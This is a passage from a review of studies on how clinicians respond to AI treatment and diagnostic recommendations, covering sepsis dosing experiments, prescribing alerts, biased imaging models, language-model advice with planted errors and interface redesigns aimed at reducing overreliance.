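A treatment's value covers the rest of the stay, so a treatment can score well because it tends to leave patients in a state from which other patients recovered.

These recommendations are hard to evaluate because, as with antidepressants, nobody sees how a patient would have done on a different treatment. The usual check gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the system would have recommended. According to Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, critics found that early systems sometimes recommended nonsensical treatment and recommended too little treatment for the sickest patients.

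One group of critics argued that nearly two thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and so had no need of the AI Clinician. Its developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this argument treats doctors' habits as the gold standard. They cited a later randomized trial in which giving vasopressors earlier improved control of shock. The reply is fair, since a system can only improve on doctors by departing from what they do. But a departure can also be a mistake, and the treating doctor can't easily tell whether it is. As of early 2026, no hospital had adopted such a system for routine sepsis treatment.

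### How far the advice moved doctors' doses

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) tested the AI Clinician's influence on 86 intensive care doctors in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. Each doctor saw 16 patients on a computer, four of them for practice, and set a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. In the 12 main trials, the doctor saw the patient's data in one of four arms:

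- alone, as a baseline
- with a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- with the AI Clinician's doses
- with the AI Clinician's doses and a feature-based explanation

Every doctor took part in all four arms, with different patients in each. Different doctors saw the same patient in different arms, so the researchers could compare doses for that patient across arms. The table shows the average distance from the baseline dose, with vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute.

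| Added information | Fluid shift | p value | Vasopressor shift | p value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI doses | 90 ml/h | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

These shifts measure distance in either direction, so increases and decreases do not cancel out. Two groups of doctors would therefore show some shift even if neither saw any advice. This may be why the shift of 70 ml/h for other doctors' doses was far from significant, and it suggests that the true effect of the AI doses was smaller than 90 ml/h.

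Nagendran and colleagues conclude that the AI influenced doctors more than their peers did. However, the published tests compare each arm only with baseline, and the AI and peer arms differed by just 20 ml/h. The peer chart also showed what doctors had actually done with similar patients, which was presumably closer to what the participants already had in mind and would give them less reason to change their prescriptions.

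The explanation had no detectable effect beyond that of the recommended dose. It listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the average for the assigned state. A doctor can see from this why the system grouped the patient with certain others, but not why those patients should get a particular dose, so it is little help in checking the recommendation. Some participants also said the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the dose alone had already persuaded everyone open to persuasion.

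Senior doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at 1.97 out of 5 on average, and the other doctors rated it at 2.22. These ratings did not correlate with how close a doctor's doses came to the AI's. As with the antidepressant recommendations, clinicians' opinions of what helped them were a poor guide to what influenced their decisions. Doctors' general attitude to AI and years of experience also barely predicted how closely they followed it.

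Doctors' doses became more consistent, as developers of such tools often hope, when the suggested dose was lower than what the doctors gave at baseline. When it was higher, their doses varied more, plausibly because some doctors followed the suggestion while others refused to go that far.

### Why a dose shift is not a benefit

Nagendran and colleagues had no expert ratings like those in the antidepressant experiment, so they could not tell whether a changed dose was better or worse. Suppose doctors would give a patient 100 ml of fluid an hour without advice, but give 200 after seeing the AI's recommendation of 300. The measured shift is 100 ml/h either way, but the advice helped if the best dose for that patient was 250 and did harm if it was 50.

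The shift also does not show how much weight doctors gave the advice. Moving by 50 ml/h is a large concession if the AI's dose was 60 ml/h away and a small one if it was 500 ml/h away. Psychologists who study advice therefore divide the move by the distance to the advice:

*W* = (final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

A doctor who ignores the advice has a *W* of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a *W* of 1. In the example, *W* is (200 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.5. Calculating *W* for an individual doctor requires the dose that doctor chose before seeing the advice. The 2023 experiment did not record this dose, but a later experiment did.

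### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The suite had a mannequin they could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart, a handover note, and a researcher who played the nurse and gave standard answers. Each doctor assessed the patient and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour. A large screen then showed an AI recommendation with four explanations, and the doctor prescribed again. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

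Each doctor treated six patients, for a total of 228 trials. The researchers invented the recommendations, making four of the six safe and two unsafe, meaning extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was to dramatically increase vasopressors for a patient with high blood pressure and infected, leaking heart valves. The first recommendation was always safe, to build some trust. The researchers told doctors that the system had performed well on past records but nobody had yet tested it prospectively.

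Doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations (about 44 of 152) and 83% of the unsafe ones, letting through about 13 of 76. Stopping a safe recommendation was not always a mistake, because a safe dose was not necessarily the best one. But the researchers meant the question to identify doses that doctors considered dangerous, so many doctors seem to have been wary of advice that specialists had judged acceptable.

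The study's abstract reports a higher rejection rate for unsafe advice, 92%. This figure also counts doctors who would not have stopped the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, while the 29% for safe advice includes no such requests. A request for help prevents harm only if a senior colleague is available and spots the problem. Doctors also asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any recommendation, so many wanted it regardless of the AI. The rate was 57% after an unsafe recommendation and 36% after a safe one. Junior doctors asked much more often than senior doctors (70% against 28%), so a hospital that relies on this safeguard needs senior doctors available when juniors use the tool.

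The dose changes are less reassuring than the stopping rate. Vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after an unsafe recommendation, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice, by 40 ml/h compared with 80. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in *W* between safe and unsafe advice.

A rough calculation shows how doctors could reject unsafe advice more often and still give it similar weight. Among the 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data, final vasopressor doses averaged 0.30 away from the unsafe recommendation and 0.04 away from the safe one. If the average shifts were all toward the advice and also hold for this subgroup, doctors moved about a fifth of the way to the recommended dose in both cases (0.08 out of 0.38 and 0.01 out of 0.05). The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors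 had planned, so the same fraction produced a much larger change.

An average shift of one fifth of the way toward the recommended dose could mean that most doctors moved slightly or that a few moved all the way. The published dose distributions suggest the second explanation, at least for some patients. The doctors who moved most toward unsafe doses also tended to ask for a second opinion. A hospital that counted only rejected recommendations would miss these shifts.

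The researchers also tested whether a colleague could talk doctors out of a sound decision. For one of the two unsafe recommendations each doctor saw, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in and accepted a recommendation they had just said they would stop. This is too few for a reliable estimate, but the researchers could not have seen the problem if doctors had completed a vignette alone.

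### Where the doctors looked

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report what 19 of these doctors looked at, using glasses that recorded fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one place. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, so the doctors noticed that something was unusual.

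Doctors looked at the chart, monitor and mannequin no more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. This could be a sign of poor checking, but they had just examined the patient and chosen their own dose, and a dose that is far too high needs little investigation. A subtler error might require a second look at the chart, and the experiment does not show whether doctors would take one.

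The screen showed four explanations: how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives, the predicted change in the risk of death, the most important patient facts, and the past cases that had most influenced the system. Clinicians fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real increase.

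More importantly, the explanations for a given patient were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so even a close reading could not have revealed a clue that appeared only when the dose was wrong. Every recommendation came with all four explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations changed prescriptions. The evidence on that point comes from the 2023 screen experiment, where adding an explanation made no difference to the dose shift.

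Doctors rated the explanations in general at 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, much more favorably than in the screen experiment. But none of the four types of explanation had a rating that correlated with how much doctors had looked at it.

### Taking over part of a recommendation

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while treating four patients from hospital records, to capture reasoning that dose shifts and gaze do not show. The clinicians had no advice for the first patient and received recommendations from the rebuilt AI Clinician for the other three. The researchers chose moments when the system disagreed with what most doctors had done.

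Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it as a whole, and two accepted at least part of every one. The largest group, 12 clinicians, adopted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others, which the researchers call negotiating. One clinician did not disagree with a recommendation to start a vasopressor, but planned to give fluids first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. Others accepted the choice of treatment but not the amount. The middle of the system's five fluid levels was only 75 ml over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her".

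The published counts imply that the advice had no effect on 45 of the 72 decisions made with it, and that clinicians followed it completely in 12 and partly in 15. The acceptance rate is therefore 17% if only full agreement counts, or 38% if partial agreement also counts. Neither rate measures whether clinicians accepted the important part of a recommendation.

Comparing final decisions with the AI's is even less informative. Clinicians chose the same direction as the AI for both fluid and vasopressor in 42% of decisions with advice and 33% without it, so most of the agreement would probably have occurred anyway. Agreement with the choice that most senior doctors made unaided fell from 63% without advice to 50% with it. Clinicians departed from that choice in 36 decisions with advice, but fully matched the AI in only six of them. The advice may have led some clinicians away from standard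 practice and toward a treatment that neither the AI nor most doctors would have chosen. The differences were not statistically significant.

Partial acceptance can also go unnoticed when clinicians choose between drugs. A psychiatrist who sees venlafaxine recommended and prescribes duloxetine, another SNRI, may have taken the drug class from the recommendation, but a count of followed recommendations would include this as a rejection.

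To measure reliance properly, researchers would need, for each drug, the clinician's first plan, the recommendation, the final plan and a judgment of how good each was. They would also need to follow the patient for some hours, because postponing a vasopressor looks the same at first as rejecting it.

### When partial acceptance improves the decision

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) added the missing assessment of decision quality in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave 228 US critical care physicians vignettes from a set of six difficult sepsis cases. Physicians chose a treatment plan from a grid of fluid and vasopressor combinations. Five experts had rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a plan counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that case.

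The advice came from a real model that did well on past patients overall but poorly on complex cases like these. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three formats and withheld the advice for one case.

| Format | Optimal plans chosen | Optimal plans if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
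| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did far better than the model. They also did better than unaided physicians, but that difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.077). In the antidepressant experiment, by contrast, clinicians did far worse than the model.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues attribute the result to physicians adapting poor advice. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of physicians chose a neighboring plan, one step away on one of the two treatments, compared with 25.5% of unaided physicians (p = 0.09). When it was good, 21.3% chose a neighboring plan, compared with 48.7% without advice. When the advice was poor, neighboring plans were optimal much more often than more distant ones. Some physicians said the recommendation made them think again,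 and one felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

The researchers concluded that physicians seemed to adapt the advice selectively, depending on its quality, but there may be a simpler explanation. Unaided physicians were often already one step from a good recommendation and further from a poor one. If physicians move about one step toward any advice, they will reach the good recommendation and stop next to the poor one without having judged either. Moving toward the advice helps when the best plan lies between the physician's first idea and the advice, and does harm when the best plan lies in the opposite direction. With only six cases, the benefit may depend on where the best plans happened to be. The researchers also added this part of the analysis after collecting the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

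### Whether realistic settings make doctors better at rejecting bad advice

Doctors in the simulated ward stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, apparently a much safer result than in some vignette experiments. The setting may have little to do with the difference, since no experiment has compared how similar doctors respond to the same bad advice on a screen and in a ward.

The errors were unusually easy to catch. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the stopping rate. A noradrenaline dose several times higher than the doctor's own looks wrong immediately, whereas venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease looks like an ordinary prescription. The procedure also helped doctors catch errors, because they had to commit to a dose before seeing the advice and then answer a direct question about stopping it. The researchers could have included both steps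 in a vignette.

Some screen experiments produced results similar to those from the simulated ward. The dermatologists kept their correct answer 86% of the time when the AI was wrong, and the critical care physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following the poor advice they received. These measures are not equivalent to a stopping rate, but they make it hard to argue that doctors need a mannequin and a monitor to resist bad advice. The eye-tracking data also suggest that doctors made little use of the ward's richer surroundings once they had seen an unsafe dose.

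The rate could be higher or lower on a real ward than in the simulation. Eleven of the 24 clinicians who thought aloud said they would want to check the patient at the bedside, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether blood pressure responds to more fluid. Such checks, which are mostly impossible on a mannequin, could expose a bad recommendation that looks reasonable on paper. On the other hand, doctors in the simulation had no time pressure and saw one patient at a time, spending more than five minutes on each. On a busy night shift, a doctor might see the AI's dose before forming their own plan.

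## Other experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Wrong recommendations made the 220 clinicians' antidepressant choices worse, and correct ones barely improved them. In nearly all other experiments with deliberately wrong advice, the wrong advice also made decisions worse, but in some, correct advice helped much more. The experiments also differ in what clinicians could use to check the advice, such as a drug reference, the results of earlier patients, or a display of what the model had relied on.

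### Alerts about dangerous prescriptions

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied an older and simpler kind of decision support, the pop-up warnings in prescribing software. They gave nine invented cases to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight drugs to prescribe. One drug on every list was dangerous for that patient, for example because of its dose or an interaction with another drug, and the student was supposed to catch it. A clinical pharmacist rated the danger as potentially lethal in one case, serious in five and significant in three.

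Each student worked on three cases with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with none. A correct alert appeared when the student entered the dangerous drug, and it explained the problem. In the cases with incorrect alerts, the software warned against a safe drug instead of the dangerous one. Students could remove a drug or override the alert, and could open the Australian Medicines Handbook, a standard drug reference, at any point. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the handbook and believe it over the alert.

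| Alerts | Cases in which students missed the danger | Cases in which students withheld a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts cut the rate of missed dangers by about 41 percentage points. When the alerts were incorrect, students' rate of missed dangers was 29 percentage points higher than with no alerts, and they withheld the safe drug nearly two thirds of the time.

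These figures give a much lower break-even point than the antidepressant experiment. If the software warns about a share *c* of dangerous prescriptions, and students react as they did here, the percentage they miss is

8.3*c* + 77.8(1 − *c*) = 77.8 − 69.5*c*.

This equals the 49.1% they missed without alerts when *c* is about 0.41. Software that caught fewer than half of the dangers could therefore reduce the number that students missed, whereas about 68% of the antidepressant recommendations had to be correct to avoid doing harm. The comparison is loose because the calculation for alerts leaves out the safe drugs that students withheld.

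Correct alerts probably helped so much because the errors were unambiguous. Lyell and colleagues chose drugs and doses that the patient should not get under any circumstances, so a student who followed a correct alert was right. A student can also look up whether two drugs interact, but no reference book can confirm that a particular patient will do better on bupropion than on sertraline. The students also had a lot to gain, since most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair and they missed half of the dangers on their own. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment were experienced prescribers with more reason to trust their own choice.

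But the students could have checked the alerts much more than they did. Correct alerts prevented 83% of misses (40.8 out of 49.1), while false alerts overturned 61% of correct decisions to prescribe the safe drug (56.9 out of 92.6). The students followed correct alerts more readily than false ones, but the gap should have been far wider, because the handbook would have settled every case. Much of the benefit of correct alerts seems to have come from a general tendency to follow alerts. By contrast, the dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested rarely changed their answers, whether the advice was right or wrong.

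Withholding a drug may also have felt cautious, since the instructions told students to leave out anything they thought was an error. On a real ward, withholding a necessary drug can also harm a patient. Many of the students who overrode a false alert had looked it up. One wrote, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information."

One weakness of the design is that missing and false alerts always occurred together. A warning about one drug might suggest that the software has checked the whole list, or it might just draw attention away from the others. Students might have missed fewer dangers if the software had given no alerts in those cases.

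Lyell and colleagues also expected students to rely on the alerts more when they were interrupted or had longer drug lists, but found no such effect. Even without alerts, though, students missed about as many dangers on the short lists as on the long ones, so the long lists may not have been hard enough to test the idea.

Wrong advice can mislead practicing doctors similarly to students. Lyell and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, in which 26 British general practitioners said what they would prescribe in 20 invented cases and could change their answers after seeing advice. Wrong advice led some of them to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one, and more did so than chance would explain. On harder cases, the doctors were less accurate without advice but no more likely to follow wrong advice. Because the doctors answered before seeing the advice,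 this experiment could show individual changes of mind, unlike the antidepressant experiment.

### Learning from patients' results

A drug reference can't show whether a patient belongs to a group that responds well to a drug. But a clinician might find out that a model is wrong by treating patients and seeing who recovers. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians can do this under nearly ideal conditions.

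Two experiments involved 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with a fictional disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of how they were classified. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect.

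Physicians gave the effective drug to 89% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 56% of the "low sensitivity" ones. For the useless drug, the figures were 78% and 37%. Afterward they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. They rated the effective drug at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51.0 for the "low" group. The right answer for both was 50, the difference between 70% and 20%. They rated the useless drug at 67.6 and 47.2, when the right answer was 0.

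The mistake is hard to notice because the physician's own decisions affect the results. The table shows what a physician would see after treating patients at the average rates, with 30 patients in each row. The counts follow from the published rates.

| Drug and AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective, "high" | 26.8 | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
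| Effective, "low" | 16.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Useless, "high" | 23.5 | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Useless, "low" | 11.0 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 |

With the effective drug, about 19 of the 30 "high" patients recover, compared with 14 of the 30 "low" patients. The label seems to predict recovery only because the physician withheld the drug from so many "low" patients. If everyone had received it, 21 patients in each group would have recovered. To recognize that the label is uninformative, the physician has to compare only the treated patients, 70% of whom recover in each group.

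With the useless drug, the totals are equal, but the physician sees more than twice as many recoveries after treatment in the "high" group (16.4 against 7.7). To see that the drug does nothing, the physician has to compare treated patients with untreated ones, and the "high" group has only six or seven untreated patients. The ratings suggest that many physicians did not make this comparison. In both experiments, they rated the drug at close to 70 for the "high" group, which is the recovery rate among treated patients with no allowance for those who recover anyway. This could be a coincidence, but it is the rating one would expect from physicians who looked only at the patients they had treated.

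Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the classification could have been sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the AI was reliable. That is a fair defense of their first few decisions, but less convincing for the ratings they gave after 60 patients.

Another limitation is that every physician saw the labels. The labels caused the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, but they may not have caused the high ratings in general, because people often believe in a useless treatment when most patients get better anyway, whether or not an AI is involved. The participants were also self-reported physicians recruited from an online survey platform.

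A psychiatrist using a ranked list of antidepressants would get similar evidence, but less of it. Patients mostly receive drugs near the top of the list, so the psychiatrist rarely sees how similar patients do on lower-ranked drugs. If the model wrongly ranks escitalopram first for a certain type of patient, the psychiatrist will still see many such patients recover on it.

### Showing clinicians what a biased model relied on

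A clinician might also catch an error by seeing what the model based its advice on. The antidepressant experiment could not test this because its explanations were simulated. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe an experiment that did test it, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. That experiment was about diagnosis rather than the choice of a drug.

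The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave anyone aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. Another, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity.

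About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. When the model was biased, the heatmap highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density in a patient over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was working incorrectly.

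| Model | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Good advice raised their accuracy slightly and bad advice lowered it by 11 points, a pattern that resembles the antidepressant results. Heatmaps recovered at most about two of those 11 points. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have.

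Jabbour attributes this, as Malcom and Smith report, to clinicians having to understand both an explanation and what it is communicating. A bright patch over the bones shows that the model used that part of the image, but the clinician still has to work out that bone density is a clue to age and that the model is treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. Working this out only gives the clinician a reason to distrust the prediction. They must still make the diagnosis, which clinicians working alone get wrong about a quarter of the time.

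Explanations such as these heatmaps can help clinicians spot wrong advice only when the model's reasoning looks wrong. A model that focused on the lungs but misread them would still produce a reasonable heatmap. Similarly, if a model recommended venlafaxine because of a patient's chronic pain, its explanation would look sensible and give no hint that the model had overlooked the patient's heart disease.

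### Wrong advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons, and physicians can choose whether to ask for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether physicians who know about the technology's faults can still be misled. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

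Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, along with ordinary reference sources. One group got the recommendations unaltered, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians who received the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If the errors lowered reasoning scores only in the three altered cases, scores in those cases must have fallen by about 28 points.

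The trial had no group working without AI, so it compares good advice with bad advice and can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial also had no untrained group. It therefore can't show whether the course prevented any errors. The researchers planted the mistakes in the advice, so the physicians' response to them is still informative even though OpenAI has since released much stronger models than GPT-4o, which would make fewer mistakes of their own.

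Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice in this format. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The antidepressant recommendations produced a similar result. However, the 46 physicians described earlier answered more accurately with a language model's help, and *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement on patient care tasks.

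A pilot experiment from October 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used advice that combined a diagnosis with a recommended action, so it doesn't isolate prescribing either. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each judged 21 cases. GPT-4 drafted the cases and the advice, and a physician checked them. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong.

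Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about one in six of the correct ones. The researchers counted answers not given in time as rejections. Without those, the rejection rate for correct recommendations falls to about one in eight. This pilot also had nobody working without AI, so it measures how often people accept bad advice but not how much worse it made their decisions. A nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached the same one alone. Accepting was also easy, because participants only had to accept or reject each recommendation, not come up with an answer themselves.

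The pilot's feedback after every case was much clearer than the feedback physicians received in Vinas and colleagues' experiments. Even so, participants showed no clear sign of learning to tell good advice from bad, as the gap between their trust in correct and wrong recommendations did not detectably widen over the 21 cases. Knowing that the last recommendation was wrong may make people more wary in general, but it doesn't tell them what is wrong with the next one.

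### What predicts harm or help

Sánchez suggests that AI advice helps when a clinician can check it easily. In colonoscopy, for example, software marks a spot on the video and the doctor looks more closely. In a randomized trial with 685 patients, such marks raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A written diagnosis is much harder to check because the physician has to repeat most of the reasoning. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis, and no experiment described here varied the difficulty of checking while keeping everything else the same. The hypothesis fits the large benefit from correct prescribing alerts and the small benefit from correct antidepressant recommendations.

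A 2026 review of medical education, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, similarly reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. But even an easy check protects only those who use it, as the students with the handbook showed. Seeing the evidence doesn't guarantee that people will catch an error either. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a category that an AI had supposedly suggested. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Every reader could see the whole image, but choosing a category from it takes judgment, unlike looking up a drug interaction in a handbook.

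The mammogram results also suggest that knowledge of the task partly protects clinicians from wrong advice. *Confidence in AI in general practice* cites research in which only 10% of general practitioners disagreed with an AI's wrong skin cancer diagnosis. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, by contrast, usually kept their right answers when the AI was wrong. The two results are not directly comparable, because some of the general practitioners would presumably have been wrong without the AI.

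How wrong the advice looks matters too, as the extreme sepsis doses showed. Most of a well-trained model's errors would look like ordinary prescriptions. Better models will make fewer errors, but Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that people become worse at catching failures when a system is highly accurate.

A missing warning can do as much damage as a wrong recommendation. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers had a median detection rate of 71% without the AI and 39% with it for cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The students also missed more dangers when the software gave no warning about them. Similarly, if a tool ranks antidepressants without data on the patient's blood pressure or other medication, a prescriber may assume that any drug on the list is safe for the patient.

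Choosing an antidepressant involves both kinds of question. A prescriber can look up whether venlafaxine raises blood pressure, but not whether the patient will recover sooner on bupropion or sertraline. A warning about blood pressure could therefore work much like a correct prescribing alert.

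## What clinicians asked for, and interface changes that have been tested

After the antidepressant experiment, Jacobs and several colleagues asked primary care clinicians what a more useful tool would look like. Other researchers have tested interface changes meant to stop users from accepting wrong advice, mostly with people who are not clinicians. The clinicians wanted something they could use quickly, but most of the tested changes slow people down.

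### Two rounds with a prototype

Jacobs and colleagues recruited ten clinicians (six physicians, three residents and a nurse practitioner) at a large academic medical center. In 30-minute sessions, most of them individual, the clinicians described how they choose an antidepressant and then commented on mock-up screens for an invented patient. The first screen showed the patient's stability and dropout scores. The next charted the health-record codes that contributed most to each score. The last applied prescribing rules to the patient's record and marked drugs as favorable or unfavorable. For example, it marked bupropion as favorable for poor concentration.

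Many of the clinicians knew little about antidepressants other than SSRIs, so they wanted the most help after an SSRI had failed. Jacobs and colleagues used the clinicians' comments to redesign the prototype, then showed it to a group of eight, four of whom had taken part in the first round.

| First version | Redesigned version | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the patient's record | Clinician can add or remove conditions, such as fatigue, and see the recommendations change | Records leave out what the patient is worried about |
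| Search for one drug at a time | Grid of drugs side by side | Clinicians wanted to see every reasonable option |
| Dropout score alone | Score compared with other patients' scores, with next steps if the risk is in the top quarter | Some clinicians did not know what to do with a score |
| Chart of contributing facts | Link to a page on how researchers validated the model | The chart did not help clinicians decide on treatment |

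### The four requests

All the clinicians in the first round described choosing an antidepressant as a joint decision with the patient. They wanted to show a patient two drugs and their side effects, and to enter the patient's concerns, much as the sliders in Kleinerman and colleagues' experiment later allowed. In the second round, one clinician asked for a printable patient handout. Others noticed that the list of conditions lacked pregnancy and suicidality, both of which affect the choice of drug.

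The clinicians also wanted each prediction to lead to an action their clinic could take. For a patient likely to drop out, they suggested earlier follow-up, behavioral therapy and a gentler dosing schedule. They liked stability scores less. One worried that a patient labeled as stable might suffer side effects at home without getting in touch, which could happen even if the prediction was accurate.

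Third, the clinicians asked not to have to decide at every prediction whether to trust the tool. They rarely brought up trust themselves. When asked, they said they had no time to make that decision during an appointment and would make it once, based on randomized trials, a medical society's endorsement or their colleagues' experience. One said the facts in the chart felt "a little random".

This is understandable in a 20-minute appointment, but risky. A tool can improve prescribing on average and still recommend a dangerous drug for one patient, and a doctor who has already decided to trust it may not check the recommendation. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that developers would then have to work out in advance when the model is likely to be wrong, and perhaps show nothing in those cases.

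The last request, to compare the tool's output with current standards of care, came from the second round. The prototype predicted a high dropout risk for a patient whom one clinician considered fairly typical and healthy. It also marked the tricyclic nortriptyline as favorable. Unexpected results like these confused the clinicians, and most abandoned the recommendation.

### Explaining only the surprises

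Jacobs and colleagues propose explanations that clinicians open only when they want them, and that cover only how the recommendation differs from the guideline. People usually explain things to each other by saying why they chose one option over another. Because treatment guidelines are written down, software can use them to estimate what the clinician expected. An explanation for recommending nortriptyline might mention the patient's migraines, which one clinician guessed could be the reason for the recommendation.

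This could reduce underreliance, because a confused clinician is likely to reject good but unusual advice. It would help less with bad advice that looks normal, such as venlafaxine for the patient with heart disease, because the clinician would have no reason to open the explanation. The software could flag the problem only if its version of the standard included the caution about blood pressure.

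*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) describes a test of a related idea, in which people chose the best of seven exercises for invented characters. Participants made five choices without AI, then 14 with either one of several kinds of help or no help, then five more without AI. The finding in the title is about decision-making skill, which is valuable but different from catching a wrong recommendation.

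The interviews are good evidence about what would make a clinician stop using a tool, and they revealed gaps such as the missing pregnancy option. They can't show that the redesign improves prescribing, because the researchers neither scored clinicians' drug choices nor included deliberately wrong recommendations. The 14 participants were volunteers from one medical center, and no patients took part. A clinician who says a surprising drug would make them stop and think may behave differently when a patient is waiting.

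### Making people think before they accept advice

Clinicians' wish to decide once whether to trust a system resembles what some researchers consider the cause of overreliance. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) argues that people seldom examine each recommendation and its explanation, and instead follow the AI according to their general impression of how good it is. The paper proposes cognitive forcing, which interrupts this habit at the moment of decision, as checklists and diagnostic time-outs already do in medicine.

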